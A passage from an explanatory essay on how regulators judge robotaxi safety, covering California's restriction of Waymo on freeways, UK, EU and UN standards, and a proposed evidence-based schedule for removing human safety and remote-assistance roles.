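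The decision therefore depends mostly on the safety case. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires it to cover functional safety (what happens when parts fail), safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. The department can consult outside experts, and it must be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of an accident, death or injury, or of making an injury worse. The Cruise crash of 2023 is an example of that last risk, because the car's second movement caused much of the harm. The rules set no numerical limit for "unreasonable".

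New evidence can also arrive after the responsible agency has made its decision. In California, the DMV judges whether the cars are safe on the road, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service. The DMV approved Waymo's expansion to more of the state in November 2025, a month before the San Francisco blackout. San Diego's transit agency cited the blackout in a protest to the commission, warning that stopped cars could block buses and trolleys. The commission's staff replied that road safety was the DMV's responsibility. They did ask Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions, and they approved its updated passenger safety plan in August 2026, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The DMV can still restrict a permit after granting it.

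*A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) describes Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as a national framework for authorisation and liability. The Act calls for safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver and harder to check with crash statistics, but it may be easier to apply to a single event. For example, a careful and competent driver wouldn't accelerate to highway speed in a closed lane, so a car that does this falls short of the standard.

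The Act also counts a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A car with an attentive safety driver would fail that test, while one that sends occasional questions to a remote assistant could pass.

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) examined two other sets of rules, UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping and the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles. Both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. The EU links its criteria to the system's operational design domain, but the UN regulation doesn't, so it is less clear which human drivers, on which roads, the system should be compared with. The review also found it unclear how developers should handle anything beyond overall accident statistics. Those statistics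 don't include blocked ambulances or near misses with road crews. UN negotiators have worked on a broader regulation for automated driving systems, with a vote planned for June 2026.

China formerly set a threshold for supervision itself, requiring about one remote operator for every three cars. Compliance with such a rule is easy to check, but a higher ratio of cars to operators doesn't show that the cars have improved, so a regulator that relaxes the rule needs other evidence of improvement.

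### What would reopen California's freeways?

The order of 11 November applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can therefore collect new freeway miles in California to prove its case only with a specialist at the wheel.

The restriction stays until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars will consistently recognise dangers on the road, including roadworks and emergency vehicles, and react to them properly. The DMV has given no timeline, and none of these published conditions includes a number. Under state rules, a company applies to have a restriction lifted by submitting data on how it has dealt with the deficiencies, and the DMV must lift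 the restriction once satisfied.

This leaves the department free to consider many kinds of evidence, which is reasonable for a problem that nobody has measured well. It also means Waymo doesn't know what evidence will be enough, and the public won't be able to check the decision against a standard set in advance.

A convincing submission would probably start with tests at thousands of separate closures, with a specialist aboard each car. The specialist must take over if a car heads for the cones, so Waymo would have to count each takeover as a failure unless a simulation clearly showed that the car would have stopped or turned away. The tests should include closures missing from the company's planning data, since crews sometimes set up early or in the wrong place. They should also measure what a car does after entering a closed lane by mistake.

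Police traffic breaks are too rare for this approach. Waymo could stage them on a closed road with the Highway Patrol, varying the number of patrol cars, their speed and the gaps between them. Success would show that the cars can handle a traffic break now that engineers know about it. It would be much weaker evidence that they can handle a police manoeuvre nobody has thought to test. The department would have to judge that from the wider evidence on how the cars handle surprises.

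California's rules allow limits on fleet size, roads and hours, so the department could reopen freeways gradually, starting with daytime driving on a few of them. But crews do much of their work at night, so a clean daytime record would not justify removing the limit on hours.

### Removing people one job at a time

California's permits provide steps for removing the person in the driver's seat, but not for removing remote assistants or the staff who keep cars away from trouble. A company could treat each of these jobs separately and collect evidence before removing it.

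| Job to remove | Evidence needed first | Reason to bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Few takeovers that prevented harm, and safe stops when the system fails | Dangerous errors that a driver would have caught |
| Continuous remote monitoring | Random checks that find very few errors the car didn't report | A rise in unreported errors |
| Remote answers to one type of question | The car's own answers are at least as accurate over thousands of separate cases | Wrong decisions on that question |
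| Staff who route cars around closures or floods | Cars handle these hazards without advance warning, in tests with a specialist aboard | Any entry into a closed lane or deep water |
| Recovery crews | Cars almost never get stranded, including during blackouts and storms | Blocked roads or stranded passengers |

The third row is the most practical place to start, because companies can gather the evidence without extra risk. When a car asks an assistant whether a school bus has its signals on, the software could record its own best answer before the assistant replies. Engineers could later check both answers against the video. If the software's answers were right more often than the assistants' over several thousand buses, in different cities and kinds of weather, it would be hard to justify continuing to ask. If the software were wrong in fog, the company could limit the question to foggy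 conditions.

Waymo has let its cars ask for human help less often at dark traffic signals during a blackout. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco outage. Some of them had help, but even if none had and they had made no mistakes, that would only show an error rate below about one in 2,300 for one city on one day. The change may well be right, but outsiders would need the results from later outages to know.

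If a company removed its closure planners and its remote assistants in the same month and incidents rose, it would not know which group had been preventing them. It could instead remove one group from a few randomly chosen areas and compare incidents there with those in the other areas, as long as it stopped the trial at the first sign of danger.

California would still require people for some jobs even if the cars passed every test. Since July 2026, companies with driverless cars there have had to keep remote staff who can immobilise a car, let an emergency official move it, or move it as the official directs. Within two minutes of receiving an emergency message, the companies must also tell their fleets to leave or avoid an area. Software could send that instruction, but people would still have to answer the emergency line.
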